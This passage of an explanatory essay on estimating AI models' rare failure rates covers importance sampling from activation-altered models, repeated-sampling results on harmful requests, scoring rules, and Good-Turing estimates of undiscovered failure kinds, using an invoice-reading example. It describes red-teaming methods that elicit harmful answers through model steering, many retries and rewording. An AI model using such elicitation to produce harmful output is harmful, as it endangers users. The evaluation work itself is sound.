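Schwarzer and Niekum suggest changing the model so that its rare failures are easier to forecast. During training, they repeatedly use a small part of a large set to forecast the worst results in the whole set, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast error. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version reduced it by a median factor of 3.3 for one small model. The large set presumably has to include some of the rare inputs, so this may not help with a class of inputs nobody has thought of.

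In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured the elicitation probabilities with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary repeated sampling needs. They altered a model's internal activity to make it less safe, sampled from the altered model, and weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If 50 of 500 answers are harmful and each is 1,000 times as likely under the altered model, the original model's estimated probability of a harmful answer is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 0.0001.

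Their results also show that trying each request only once can miss many failures. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it responded once to each. After 10,000 tries at each request, 74% had produced at least one harmful answer. Harmless rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a low estimate for one wording is weak evidence about another.

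Forecasts this small need a different measure of accuracy. If the true probability is 0.0001, forecasts of 0.001 and 0.00001 have almost the same Brier score, although one is a hundred times the other. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a measure that depends on the ratio between the forecast and the true probability, and can penalise underestimates more than overestimates.

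### How far doubt should spread

Finding one weak class is some evidence that others exist. Statisticians can account for this by assuming that the failure rates of related classes come from a common distribution, and estimating that distribution from all the classes together. Failures in one class then raise the estimated failure rates of the others, especially those with little data. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues let results for Python affect estimates for C++, but treat coding and law as separate. For the invoice model, problems with handwriting should raise more doubt about typed invoices with handwritten corrections than about clean typed ones.

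For example, Tunctürk and colleagues had three models read the official hazard statements for chemicals from images of web pages. None of the models failed in about 20 runs on chemicals with a single statement, but their records on chemicals with several statements were very different.

| Model | Failures with several statements | Failures with one statement | Upper estimate of failure rate with one statement |
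|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 70 | 0 of 20 | 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 of 69 | 0 of 18 | 11.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 70 | 0 of 20 | 13.7% |

The last column differs mainly because of failures on the other class. Those failures, at a rate of 43%, raised the upper estimate for this class by only about six points. However, the researchers tested just two chemicals in the single-statement class, ten times each, so these estimates depend heavily on the starting assumptions.

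This approach still needs a list of classes. To estimate how many failures belong to kinds that nobody has found, a red team can use the Good-Turing estimate. Suppose a team has found 50 failures and sorted them into 20 kinds, of which 12 came up only once. The chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is roughly

kinds seen once / failures found = 12/50 = 24%

This is because each of the 50 failures, if it had come last, would have been a new kind only if no other failure in the list matched it. That is true of 12 of the 50.

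The 24% is the chance that the next failure, rather than the next invoice, will be of a new kind. If the team made 1,000 attempts to get its 50 failures, the chance that the next attempt will reveal a new kind of failure is only 12/1,000, or 1.2%. The 24% is also imprecise because it is based on only 50 failures. If four kinds came up exactly twice, its margin of error is about 16 percentage points.

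A related formula, the Chao1 estimator, gives a rough minimum for the total number of kinds:

kinds found + (kinds seen once)² / (2 × kinds seen twice)

Here that is 20 + 144/8, or 38, so at least 18 kinds probably have not been found yet. Some may be so rare that no customer will ever run into them.

Both estimates are useful in software fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to find security flaws. *STADS* (2018) treats the paths that inputs take through a program like species in an ecological survey. If 50 paths each came up exactly once in 10 million inputs, the chance that the next input will take a new path is about 1 in 200,000. A tester can estimate the remaining risk from this and stop when it is low enough.

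The Good-Turing estimate assumes that the search continues in the same way. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) therefore limits the guarantee to attackers with no more resources and no better fuzzer than the tester. Many fuzzers choose their next inputs based on what they have already found, which can bias the estimate. *STADS* sets out to measure that bias.

Human searchers adapt even more. A team that finds a problem with handwriting will probably try more handwriting, which adds repeats and lowers the estimate even though the team has learned nothing about other kinds of failure. If the company pays only for new kinds, the team will avoid repeats and the estimate will rise. Sorting the failures into finer categories also raises it. Attackers who train against a repaired system, as KataGo's opponents did, may find failures that the old search would rarely have found.

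### A small correction or broad distrust

The case for a small correction is that most known faults matter very little in use. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of operation. Fixing 100 such faults would prevent one failure every 50 years, while fixing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten times as many. A red team can therefore find many failures in a very reliable system. *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) similarly argues that developers may waste testing budgets on failures that users will rarely or never meet.

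Supporters of broad distrust can reply that the finding is also evidence about the test set. Whoever built it overlooked handwritten invoices and may have overlooked other things. Changing the weights can't fix this because, as Zhao points out, it can't replace observations from regions the test left out. The IBM argument also depends on ordinary use. An attacker who learns how to trigger a 5,000-year fault can do so every day, and Zhao accepts that attackers who adapt fall outside an operational profile and need a separate security assessment.

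I would not pick a lower number for everything. Suppose the company compares recent invoices with everything it has tested and finds that 5% are of untested kinds (such as photographs taken at an angle), 0.5% are handwritten, and the rest are typed. The model's overall accuracy is 93.8% if it misreads every untested invoice and 98.8% if it reads them all correctly. If a tenth of the untested invoices are as hard to read as handwritten ones and the others are like typed ones, it is 98.4%.

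Those figures support correcting the confidence scores locally and widening the range around the published figure. Typed invoices keep their 0.99 because the red team found nothing that counts against it. The company can publish 98.4% with a range of 93.8% to 98.8%, and can narrow that range most quickly by testing some of the invoices in the untested 5%. Testing a hundred angled photographs would help more than testing another 10,000 typed invoices.

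Broad distrust makes more sense when attackers have something to gain and software can't recognise the weak class. The company then can't keep two scores, and the share of bad cases depends on what the attackers do. At a 20% share, a score of 0.90 for every invoice was nearly as good as the best single score. A company that expects such an attack could reasonably lower all its scores in advance, or have a person check every payment above a certain amount.

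The company also has to decide when to revise the figure again. Zhao recommends naming the changes that require a new assessment, including changes to the model, its users or the method of judging answers. The share of handwritten invoices is an obvious thing to track, because software can count them without anyone checking the amounts. If that share passes 1.7%, the combined accuracy on typed and handwritten invoices falls below 98%.
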